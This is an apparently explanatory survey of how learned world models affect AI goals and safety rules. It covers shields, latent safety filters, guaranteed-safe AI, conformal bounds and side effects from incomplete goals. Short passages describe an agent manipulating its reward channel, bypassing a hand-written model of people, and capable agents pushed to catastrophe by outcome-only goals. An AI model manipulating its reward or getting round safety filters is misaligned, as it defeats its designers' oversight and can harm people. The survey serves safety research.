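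Instead of describing a diamond, the designers could show the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and define its goal as more of whatever causes the pictures. But a picture has many causes, including the light, the diamond and the geological pressure that formed it, so pictures alone don't determine which one the agent should produce. Using several kinds of data might narrow it down. If pictures, scratch tests and X-ray measurements share only one cause, it is probably the diamond. An advanced agent might face another problem, which Arbital attributes to Christiano. If the agent can reason about distant superintelligences, they could run many simulations of agents like it and so influence what it considers the most likely cause of its data.

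When several categories in the model fit the goal, the agent could ask people which one they meant instead of averaging over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks category A is diamond with a probability of 60% and category B with a probability of 40%, and that it can make ten units of B with the resources needed for one unit of A. Making A yields 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 expected diamonds, and making B yields 0.4 × 10 = 4. An averaging agent therefore makes only B and has a 60% chance of producing no diamonds, which asking one question could prevent. The agent also doesn't need an answer for every strange case if it can recognise which cases are unclear and choose plans that avoid them.

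To ask people for help, the agent must identify them, and "programmer" is another term that a vocabulary change can affect. An agent that defines programmers in terms of carbon atoms might no longer find any in a quantum model, so it couldn't ask them for help with the change. In practice, designers may be able to keep this part of the model stable. According to Arbital, the whole problem may be avoidable for an agent with known algorithms if its representation changes slowly enough for programmers to review the updates, or if most updates leave the important levels of the model unchanged.

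Goals about percepts, meaning the agent's own sensor data, are unaffected by changes in the model's vocabulary. The set of possible camera images stays the same whatever theory the agent uses to explain them, which is why AIXI can change its hypotheses without changing its goal. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. A separate reward channel also gives the agent something to manipulate.

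More recent work studies when a reliable translation exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that some linear map, possibly unknown, converts a very capable model's features exactly into the features people use. The evidence for this comes mostly from language and other foundation models, where researchers often find human concepts represented linearly. The assumption looks less secure for learned world models, since the robot-arm encoders trained on ordinary task recordings were far from a linear function of the true joint angles. *Natural Latents* (2025) approaches the natural abstraction question theoretically, looking for properties of a concept that would guarantee its translation between models.

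### Hard-coded parts inside a learned model

Designers could also define by hand only the few variables that matter for safety and let the agent learn the rest, much as pix2pred and UniPred do with goal predicates. AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Koen Holtman debated this idea online.

Holtman considered it almost routine engineering to combine hand-written and learned parts in a world model. In a Bayesian network or a causal graph, each variable has a rule that determines its value from other variables, and a programmer can write some of these rules and train others. Holtman saw learning everything from scratch as partly a fashion in machine learning research. People who build industrial robots and self-driving cars never stopped writing parts of the world model by hand.

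Byrnes doubted that this would work for an agent with general intelligence, which has to form new concepts. Suppose programmers supply five million labelled variables. The agent then adds unlabelled ones, perhaps one for a chess tactic it has just thought of and another for a piece of Styrofoam stuck to its leg. Some of the new variables will overlap with the old ones. For example, if the agent learns far more about infinite series than the programmers' variable for them can express, it may build a better variable and use that instead.

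Byrnes worried most about designers attaching an agent's concern for people to a hand-written model of human beings. One way this could fail is that the model might respond to things that aren't human, such as teddy bears, and the agent would then weigh their "welfare" against that of people. For example, suppose a robot works in a warehouse with five workers and 1,000 teddy bears. If its built-in model mistakes 2% of the bears for people, the robot would protect 20 bears alongside the five workers.

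The agent could also bypass the built-in model by learning to predict people with its own variables, as it would predict any complicated machine. In the warehouse, the robot could represent a worker as a warm obstacle that walks at a certain speed and usually stops at the door. Its predictions would be excellent, but the built-in variable for a person would stay inactive, and so would every rule that depends on it. This is another case of re-encoding, but with variables the agent has added itself. More training could make the bypass more likely, because the learned variables would keep improving while the hand-written ones stayed the same.

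Holtman replied that Byrnes had the wrong kind of network in mind. In Holtman's designs, each variable stands for a huge part of the present or future state of the world, rather than a single concept such as an infinite series. The learned details are inside the functions that connect these variables, so designers can change the structure that the agent plans with even if nobody can interpret those functions. Byrnes had found these designs confusing when they first appeared, partly because they didn't seem to solve this problem.

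Both positions can be right, because they concern different kinds of goals. Designers can write a rule about the structure of planning, such as which future states the agent takes into account, without finding what represents people in the learned functions. They would have to find it to write a goal about people's welfare, and Holtman's reply doesn't explain how. Byrnes has continued to work on that question by studying the brain, where the same problem seems to arise. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes argues that the brain must have some way to ground concepts it learns without labels, since people do come to care about the welfare of others. If researchers could work out how, designers might be able to attach a goal to a learned concept without writing the concept themselves.

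## Enforcing safety rules on fixed and learned models

A safety rule can be easier to attach to a model than a concern for people's welfare, because the rule may depend on only a few facts. For example, "never enter room 4 while the door is shut" depends only on where the robot is and whether the door is open. Engineers usually enforce such rules with a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action against a model and replaces any action that would break the rule. How they build the filter depends on whether the model has variables for the facts in the rule.

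### Shielding with named variables

The warehouse robot's hand-written model has both variables, so an engineer can write the rule in linear temporal logic:

G( (¬room4 ∧ ¬door-open) → X ¬room4 )

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Whenever the robot is outside room 4 and the door is shut, the robot must still be outside room 4 one step later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, turn such formulas into a filter they call a shield:

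1. An algorithm converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of whatever the rule depends on. Here it stores whether the robot was outside room 4 with the door shut one step ago.
2. The automaton and a model of the environment together define a game. At each step the environment moves (a worker might shut the door), then the robot moves. The robot loses if it ever breaks the rule.
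3. The algorithm deletes every position in which the robot has already lost. Then it deletes every position where some move by the environment would leave the robot with no action that leads to a remaining position. It repeats this until there is nothing more to delete. The positions left over are the winning region, from which the robot can always keep the rule.
4. During operation, the shield blocks any action that would leave the winning region.

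In the original warehouse, the robot always has a harmless action available, so the algorithm deletes only actions that are themselves violations. While the door is shut, the shield blocks moving right from room 3 and moving left from room 5. The box can be in 11 locations, so the shield blocks 22 of the 1,320 combinations of state and action.

Repeated deletion matters when a violation becomes unavoidable before it happens. Suppose the robot can also drive fast, but needs a whole room to brake when it does. If it arrives in room 3 at speed with the door shut, it will roll into room 4 whatever it does next. The algorithm deletes that position, so the shield blocks the fast move out of room 2. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything has visibly gone wrong.

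The shield can list the safe actions before the agent chooses, or correct the agent's choice afterwards. Either way, it needs no access to the agent's inner workings, so it can also protect an agent that is still learning. The computation only has to include what the rule depends on. This rule doesn't depend on the box, so 20 combinations of room and door are enough.

A shield doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete its task. On the usual trip, the robot starts in room 3 with the door shut, and it can open the door only from room 5 or 6. The shield keeps it out of room 4, so the delivery has to wait until a worker opens the door.

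The proof also depends on the model and the grounding. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real environment can do. If the model leaves out that the robot sometimes slides one room too far on a wet floor, the robot can slide from room 2 into room 4 even though the shield worked as designed. If the door detector reports a shut door as open 2% of the time, the shield will let the robot in on those occasions.

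### Filters trained on a latent state

A latent state has no variable called door-open, so engineers use examples instead of a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced this approach, the latent safety filter, for failures that are hard to model by hand. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, describe the usual parts. The world model supplies the current latent state z and a prediction z′ of the state after an action a. A classifier, trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe, gives each latent state a score r, which is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The filter then learns a function Q with the update rule

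Q(z, a) = min{ r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

- r is the safety margin right now.
- Q(z′, a′) is the margin the robot can expect if it takes action a′ in the predicted next state.
- The maximum picks the safest next action, so this part is the best margin the robot can still maintain after doing a.
- The minimum takes the lower of the present margin and the future one. Q is therefore the worst margin the robot will ever reach, if it does a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

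The Bellman equation for rewards adds them up, so a later gain can offset an earlier loss. If the equation takes the minimum instead, no gain can offset even a momentary failure.

Suppose the robot is approaching the vase with a present margin of 0.8. If it drives fast, the best margin it can maintain afterwards is −0.3, so Q = min{0.8, −0.3} = −0.3. If it drives slowly, the future margin is 0.5, so Q = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter rejects the fast move and uses the action with the highest Q instead. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that if even the safest action has a negative value, the model predicts that the system will fail whatever it does.

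The states where some action has a positive Q correspond to a shield's winning region, but the filter only estimates that region's boundary. In one of the original experiments, the latent state had 544 numbers, so there were far too many possible states to check each one. Researchers instead train Q by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, usually with a discounted version of the rule.

Kim and colleagues also tested a simpler filter that doesn't need Q. It uses the world model to predict the results of the next several proposed actions, and switches to a prewritten backup plan if the predicted chance of failure is too high at any point. It requires less training, but someone has to know a safe backup plan, and the filter can't detect failures beyond its last predicted step.

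All these filters depend on a world model's predictions, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that the model can hallucinate in situations its training data covers poorly. Even in familiar situations, the same action can have several outcomes. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, where the same motion may deliver the egg or flip it, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot can't see. Their method, LUCID, has the filter assume the worst next state within a set of plausible ones. It cut the failure rate on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%. The set has to exclude impossible outcomes, because a filter that guards against them will reject safe actions.

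### What has to be redone after retraining

The classifier, Q and the fallback policy all take z as input, so they work only with the encoder they were trained on. Retraining the encoder, even on the same data, can rotate or reflect the coordinates. Suppose the classifier's score is the first coordinate, z₁, and the new encoder reverses its sign. The filter would then swap the safe and unsafe labels for every state, without any error message.

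| Part | Fixed vocabulary, new camera network | Learned vocabulary, new encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the rule | Keep the formula | Keep the labelled images |
| Link to the sensors | Retrain and retest the door detector | Encode the images again and retrain the classifier |
| Safe region | Keep it unless the dynamics have changed | Learn Q and the fallback policy again |
| Error estimates | Measure again | Measure again and reset the threshold |

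The formula still applies when the model changes because it refers to a room and a door rather than coordinates. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) keeps the rule and the model separate in its safety game. Each position in the game pairs a state from the environment model with a state from the rule's automaton, and the automaton receives only actions and labels such as "door open". Engineers can therefore replace the model and solve the game again without rewriting the rule.

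They could do much the same with a latent model by training one classifier for "the robot is in room 4" and another for "the door is open", then passing their outputs to the automaton. A new encoder would require new classifiers but no new rule. The same two classifiers could also serve other rules about the room and the door, whereas a single safe-or-unsafe classifier needs new labels for each rule. But the rule's meaning can still shift slightly. If the old classifier counted a half-open door as open and the new one counts it as shut, the robot will behave differently even though the formula is unchanged.

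The automaton also solves the problem that some moments can't be labelled correctly without knowing what came before. An image of the robot in room 4 with the door shut may show a violation, or it may show a robot that entered properly before a worker shut the door. A latent state with a memory might contain the information needed to tell which, but the automaton is designed to store it.

### Goals and rules given by example or in words

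Users may want to add a rule after training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets them do this without retraining, by supplying a picture of the situation to avoid. During training, the system uses images from the world model's training data as possible prohibitions, and learns a filter that takes the forbidden image as an extra input. A latent state counts as a failure if it is within a calibrated threshold of that image's encoding. However, the encoder determines which states are close. A picture of a broken vase in room 4 might also forbid an intact vase there, if the encoder hardly distinguishes the two.

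*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) connects written instructions to latent states. Its system, LAGO, trains one network for two tasks. Given an action, the network predicts the next latent state. Given an instruction and a number ρ between 0 and 1, it predicts the latent state that far through the rest of the task. It learns the second task from 10,000 expert demonstrations, each labelled with an instruction. For example, to predict frame 10 from frame 0 of a 41-frame demonstration, the network is given ρ = 10/40 = 0.25.

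To plan, LAGO predicts five subgoals, at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It then imagines many ten-step action sequences and looks for the lowest cost, which is roughly

cost = Σₖ λᵏ × (distance between subgoal k and the closest point of the imagined trip)

A λ below 1 gives the earlier subgoals more weight. The agent recomputes the subgoals as it moves. In Kingdom, a grid world with water the agent can't escape, LAGO succeeded 84% of the time at difficulty 10, compared with 30% for a policy that imitated the same demonstrations. It did less well at moving a cube with a robot arm, succeeding 29% and 11% of the time over the two longest distances, compared with 45% and 40% for imitation.

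In LAGO, an instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon" stands for the latent states that followed it in the demonstrations. Anything else those demonstrations had in common can become part of its meaning. The instruction also only sets a target, and no term in the cost function forbids water. The agent presumably avoids water because the experts walked around it and because ending up in it gets the agent no closer to the later subgoals. LAGO's encoder stays frozen, so replacing it would mean retraining the connection between words and states.

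People can also teach a safety preference by comparing imagined trips. In Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a user first drives a car inside a learned simulator, where crashes do no damage. The user then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice. A reward model learns from these answers using

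p(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips. If the user prefers the first clip for an ordinary reason, the target probability might be 0.75, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the second clip is unsafe, the target is 1. No finite difference reaches that, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. In tests with real users, safety reasons could make the car considerably safer, sometimes at some cost to performance. But the result is still a reward, and a planner may accept a small risk of a crash if the expected gain is large enough.

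### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the approach behind shielding to far more powerful systems. Its framework has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's outputs, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model, or at least bounds the probability that it does. The warehouse shield is a small example, with the game-solving algorithm as its verifier.

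The definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. What the model must include therefore depends on the specification. For the rule about room 4, it needs to represent only a position and a door, so it can leave out the vase. For "Cause no damage", it would have to represent the vase and everything else in the building that can break.

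Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models people have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
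| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A latent model like Dreamer's would be at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues put programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They put hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems high for a file like the warehouse robot's, since nobody has proved that it is a sound abstraction.

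They also rank specifications, from level 0 (none) to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. The rule about room 4 is a level 3 specification, written by hand for a limited property. If neural networks determine when "door open" is true, the rule moves to level 4. Under this ranking, learned grounding is therefore an acceptable drawback when it lets specifications use concepts that are hard to define formally.

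The paper also gives a simple way to account for model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the run lasts 10,000 steps, that is 99%, though the value of ε is hard to justify.

### Whether a proof about a model is worth having

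The main criticism is that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that its onboard software was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

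Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats involve people, whom nobody can model precisely. Proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a claim the framework doesn't make, because its supporters proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

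In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the framework, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. It only has to allow a range that always contains the real behaviour. For example, it can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. A monitor can compare predictions with observations during operation and switch to a more cautious controller when they disagree. The paper adds that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down.

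This caution answers the demand for perfect precision, but it can make a shield too restrictive. Suppose the rule were "never *be* in room 4 while the door is shut", and the model allowed for workers shutting the door at any moment. The robot could then never be sure of keeping the rule in room 4, so a shield would ban it from the room entirely, cutting the warehouse in two. Allowing a wide range for each variable also doesn't help with variables the designers left out. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the hard question remains there, although the framework makes it easier to see where to look.

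### Two research programmes

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the framework through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, originally led. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) cancelled a competition for a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed, because Dalrymple expected rapidly improving frontier models to provide many of them anyway. The programme put more effort into its modelling and proof tools instead.

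Nora Ammann now directs the programme and has published version 2.0 of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. In these areas, the proof is about a formal system, or something close to one, so Dickson's criticism is much weaker. Starting with them leaves the harder task of modelling the physical and social world for later.

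The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the framework, is pursuing a related idea called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories about the world, another uses them to answer questions, and both keep track of uncertainty. The AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. Suppose it gives 90% probability to a theory in which an action is harmless and 10% to one in which the action has a 30% chance of causing harm. The total probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, even though the action is harmless under the most likely theory.

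In July 2026 Bengio's nonprofit LawZero released a formal safety case for the idea, announcing it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The safety case concerns a predictor trained on natural-language statements that carry information about their context. It aims to show that such a system can honestly predict what agents will do without choosing its outputs to achieve goals. The predictor's vocabulary is in effect ordinary language, so people can ask it about harm directly, but the answer still depends on what it has learned the words to mean.

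### Bounds for learned models

Some researchers try to obtain guarantees without leaving the latent space. Their main tool is conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound on the next one. Engineers run the model on n recorded transitions that they kept out of training and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the next error stays within it with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the engineers accept a total risk of 10%, or 0.5% per step. With 199 recorded transitions, the position is 200 × 0.995 = 199, so the bound is the largest error they recorded. With fewer transitions, the method gives no finite bound.

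Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply this to a model based on LeWorldModel. They calibrate three things separately:

| Calibrated part | What the bound covers |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | The real next latent state lies within a certain region around the predicted one |
| Familiar region | New latent states like those in the calibration data lie in this region with a chosen probability |
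| Constraint checker | Only a small, chosen share of rule-breaking images scores high enough to pass as safe |

The planner computes a tube around its plan that should contain the real latent trajectory, and requires the whole tube to stay inside the familiar and safe regions. This improved safety and success on the tasks tested, which included keeping a cube below a certain height and limiting the angle of a robot's joint.

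The guarantee assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by calibrating on randomised trips with varied starts and goals. But a planner chooses actions by optimisation, which, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety, can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Keeping the plan to familiar situations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

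The rules in these experiments also relied partly on a fixed vocabulary. Nath and colleagues labelled the checker's training images using the simulator's own constraints, so the checker is a learned version of a rule that someone had already written in physical variables. In a real kitchen or warehouse, people or extra sensors would have to supply those labels. The calibration uses a frozen encoder, so a new encoder would invalidate all three bounds.

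LUCID uses conformal prediction to decide how far a next state may differ from the model's prediction and still count as plausible. This limits how pessimistic the filter becomes but doesn't by itself bound the chance of an accident.

Another approach is to measure abstraction error, which is how much the learned model's transitions and rewards differ from the real ones. If the total difference in transition probabilities is at most 0.001 at every step, then over 50 steps the real probability of breaking a rule is at most 5 percentage points higher than the probability the verifier computes in the model.

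*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) cites work showing that agents can learn world models with measurable error of this kind. Delgrange considers current estimates of that error too conservative and too static. They often assume that the data distribution stays the same, although a learning agent changes where it goes. In one example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimate for each part of the environment as the robot gathers data, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough evidence. This is a research agenda, and no verifier can yet do this at scale.

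## Harm through variables the model leaves out

Every world model leaves something out, as the delivery robot's model left out forklifts. An agent can't foresee harm that depends on a variable missing from its model. If the variable is in the model but missing from the goal, the agent foresees the harm but gives it no weight when choosing actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot can cross room 4 slowly in 10 seconds or fast in 4 seconds, and each fast crossing has a 30% chance of knocking over and breaking the vase. A delivery crosses the room twice. With the original 220-state model, the planner compares only the times, so it chooses to drive fast and saves 12 seconds. The engineers then add the variable "vase intact or broken" and the 30% chance of breakage to the model. The planner now predicts a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of breaking the vase during the delivery. It still chooses to drive fast,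 because its goal is only to get the box to room 2 quickly.

The two robots behave identically, but they need different repairs. With the larger model, the engineers can add "keep the vase intact" to the goal, and the planner will slow down in room 4. With the smaller model, they first have to add a variable for the vase's condition, a way to sense that condition, and rules for what breaks the vase. Designers may also leave a variable out on purpose, to limit what an agent can do, but the omissions in this section are accidental.

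### Goals that mention only some of what people value

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise) defines a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes and its goal didn't explicitly request. In hand-made planning domains, people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so the goal tended to cover whatever the model could change. With a learned model, the person writing the goal may not know that the model has a predicate for a vase, for example, or may misjudge how small an object must be to count as "small". Untrained users may also expect the planner to have common sense, and not think to say that it shouldn't injure anyone.

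*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much harm an incomplete goal can do. In its model, people value several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the robot's goal includes only some of them. Suppose a robot divides ten hours a day between deliveries (x) and looking after the stock (y), so x + y = 10. The owner's true value function is √x + √y, but the robot's goal includes only deliveries.

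| Hours on deliveries, x | Hours on stock, y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the robot starts at the top of the table, it makes the owner better off until it reaches the even split. It keeps going past that point because more deliveries still count as progress towards its goal. An owner who checked only the first few hours of change would conclude that the goal was good.

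The first theorem in the paper generalises the last row. If the goal rewards more of every attribute it includes, and the robot settles on a final state, then every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still trade some of it for more of an attribute the goal includes. The proof assumes that such a trade is always possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome may not be bad, and in this example the owner still has 3.16.

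Their main theorem gives two conditions for unlimited losses. The first is that, for every level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute the goal leaves out can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete goal eventually pushes the true value down to u or below, however low u is. Conversely, without compactness, at least one incomplete goal avoids this outcome.

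The square-root example can't show this because y can't go below zero. Suppose instead that the true value is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ and y can go negative, as it might if the stock were damaged. The even split is worth about −0.06. If y can fall to −10, the robot raises x to 20 and the true value drops to about −1,000. If y can fall to −20, the true value drops to about −1 million.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even balance gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. A system that maximises the sum of the first two ends with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, or 14.1 in total. In their simulations, optimisation eventually caused harm no matter which two attributes the goal included.

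These results depend on the attributes competing with each other. If the vase were in a locked cabinet, the robot would gain nothing by breaking it, and an incomplete goal would not harm the vase. Room 4 has a small trade-off, since protecting the vase adds 12 seconds to each trip. NeurIPS's summary of the paper's reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), also mentions doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

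The problem may get worse as agents become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any fixed goal based only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To prevent this through the goal alone, people would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The danger comes from competence, since an untrained robot would probably just fall over and stay there. In the paper's model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

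Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its current level, so that any progress towards the goal is a real gain. In the second, people keep revising the goal. When x is 1, a little more time on deliveries is worth three times as much as the same time on the stock, so the owner should ask for more deliveries, then stop the robot at the even split. Revising the goal is sure to help only if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. If the robot may be arbitrarily wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

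Holding unmentioned attributes steady is possible only if the model represents them.

### Side effects of incomplete models

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that every model of an open environment is incomplete, whether people write it or a program learns it. Designers can't list every precondition and indirect effect, systems are used in different settings from those they were tested in, and users disagree about what counts as harm. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and got caught in it.

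An incomplete model can also cause trouble when the goal is sensible. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to hit obstacles, stopped for seagulls that refused to move. The developers later added the knowledge that edging forward can startle the birds. They could make this repair because a stationary car is easy to notice, but many side effects are harder to notice because they don't stop the agent from finishing its task.

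The survey compares several families of remedies, most of which need a suitable variable:

| Remedy | What it involves | Result if the model has no vase variable |
|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty | People report harmful actions, and the agent replans to avoid them | The reports seem to contradict each other |
| Locked features | The agent asks before changing anything not known to be safe to change | It never asks about the vase |
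| Distance from a baseline | The agent pays a penalty for moving the world away from a reference state | A broken vase counts as no change |
| Future tasks | The agent pays a penalty for losing the ability to do other things | It can't represent any task that needs the vase |
| Environment shaping | A person rearranges the surroundings | This can still work |

One way to measure distance from a baseline is to count the states the agent can no longer reach. In the 440-state warehouse, breaking the vase puts all 220 states with an intact vase permanently out of reach, which would bring a large penalty. In the 220-state version, it puts none out of reach. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the expected number of variables a skill changes beyond those it is meant to change. Breaking the vase adds one to this count if the vase has a variable and nothing if it doesn't. Another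 weakness of simple counting is that a door left open counts as much as a broken vase.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein tested learned penalties and environment shaping in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). In one simulated task, a robot pushes a box across a room and dirties any rug it crosses. When the robot's state included the type of floor surface, feedback on 500 random combinations of state and action greatly reduced the damage. Feedback worked poorly without the surface type, because pushing the box was penalized in some places but not others. Suppose a third of the floor is rug and the penalty there is 10. Without a surface variable, the robot can learn only an average penalty of about 3.3 for pushing the box anywhere, so it has no reason to go around the rug.

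For environment shaping, a second program played a person who could rearrange the room. It observed the robot's routes and chose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase into a corner. After at most five observed trips, it found a change that prevented the damage, although the robot's model included neither the rug nor the vase. In the warehouse, someone could carry the vase out of room 4, but they would first have to notice the danger. The researchers designed both methods for harm that is undesirable but not safety-critical.

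A model can also have all the right variables but leave out some of what can happen to them. Planners often drop unlikely outcomes to save computation. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot that, when moving fast on a pavement, slides into the street one time in ten. If the planner ignores sliding, the robot has no plan when it ends up in the street and has to make one there. The paper's method keeps every outcome for actions that are fairly likely to lead to a risky state, and only the most likely outcome for other actions. In an electric-car charging task, the average number of risky states reached without a plan fell from between 12 and 20 to zero, and planning was still 21% to 46% faster than with the full model. But the method needs a list of features that make a state risky, so it can't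 help if the model lacks those features.

Agents that operate software have a similar problem when a tool's response doesn't mention everything the tool changed. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes a system that infers hidden rules, verifies them and stores them for later use. The full system completed 80% of its tasks, and removing the stored rules hurt performance more than removing any other single component tested.

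### Overheated wax and spilled rice

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a learned state lacks information that safety depends on. They contrast this with a known unknown, a variable that the designer named but no sensor measures directly. For example, an engineer can model a pan's temperature without a thermometer. A Kalman filter might then estimate it at 68°C, with a standard deviation of 6°C. If the limit is 72°C, there is about a 25% chance that the pan is already too hot, and the controller can take that into account. A learned state may not represent temperature at all, which makes temperature an unknown unknown, as it would be for a designer who never thought of it.

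In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from going above 72°C. The researchers trained one Dreamer model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of the arm lifting the pan. They gave each model a latent safety filter. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter let the wax overheat in 17 of the 20.

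On average, the camera-only filter took over well before the limit, but it usually left the pan on the hotplate. Its model poorly predicted how lifting the pan affects overheating. In one test, the model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a violation, but lifting it actually kept the wax safe.

In a simulation, a vehicle started in a hot area, and its colour camera could show burns only after the vehicle had left. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where it overheated without any visible burns. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle out.

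To measure how much an image reveals about safety, the researchers used

information share = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

where Y is the safe-or-unsafe label, X is the encoded image, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The share is 0 if the image reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it settles the question. They estimated it with a linear probe.

| Task | Sensor | Information share | Probe accuracy |
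|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% |
| Wax | Infrared camera | 0.801 | 96.9% |
| Wax | Both | 0.853 | 97.9% |
| Rice | Colour camera | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Rice | Touch sensor | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Rice | Both | 0.968 | 99.5% |

Accuracy overstates the colour camera's usefulness for the wax task, making it look almost as good as infrared. If 87 of every 100 images are safe, a probe that always answers "safe" is also right 87% of the time, but it provides no information.

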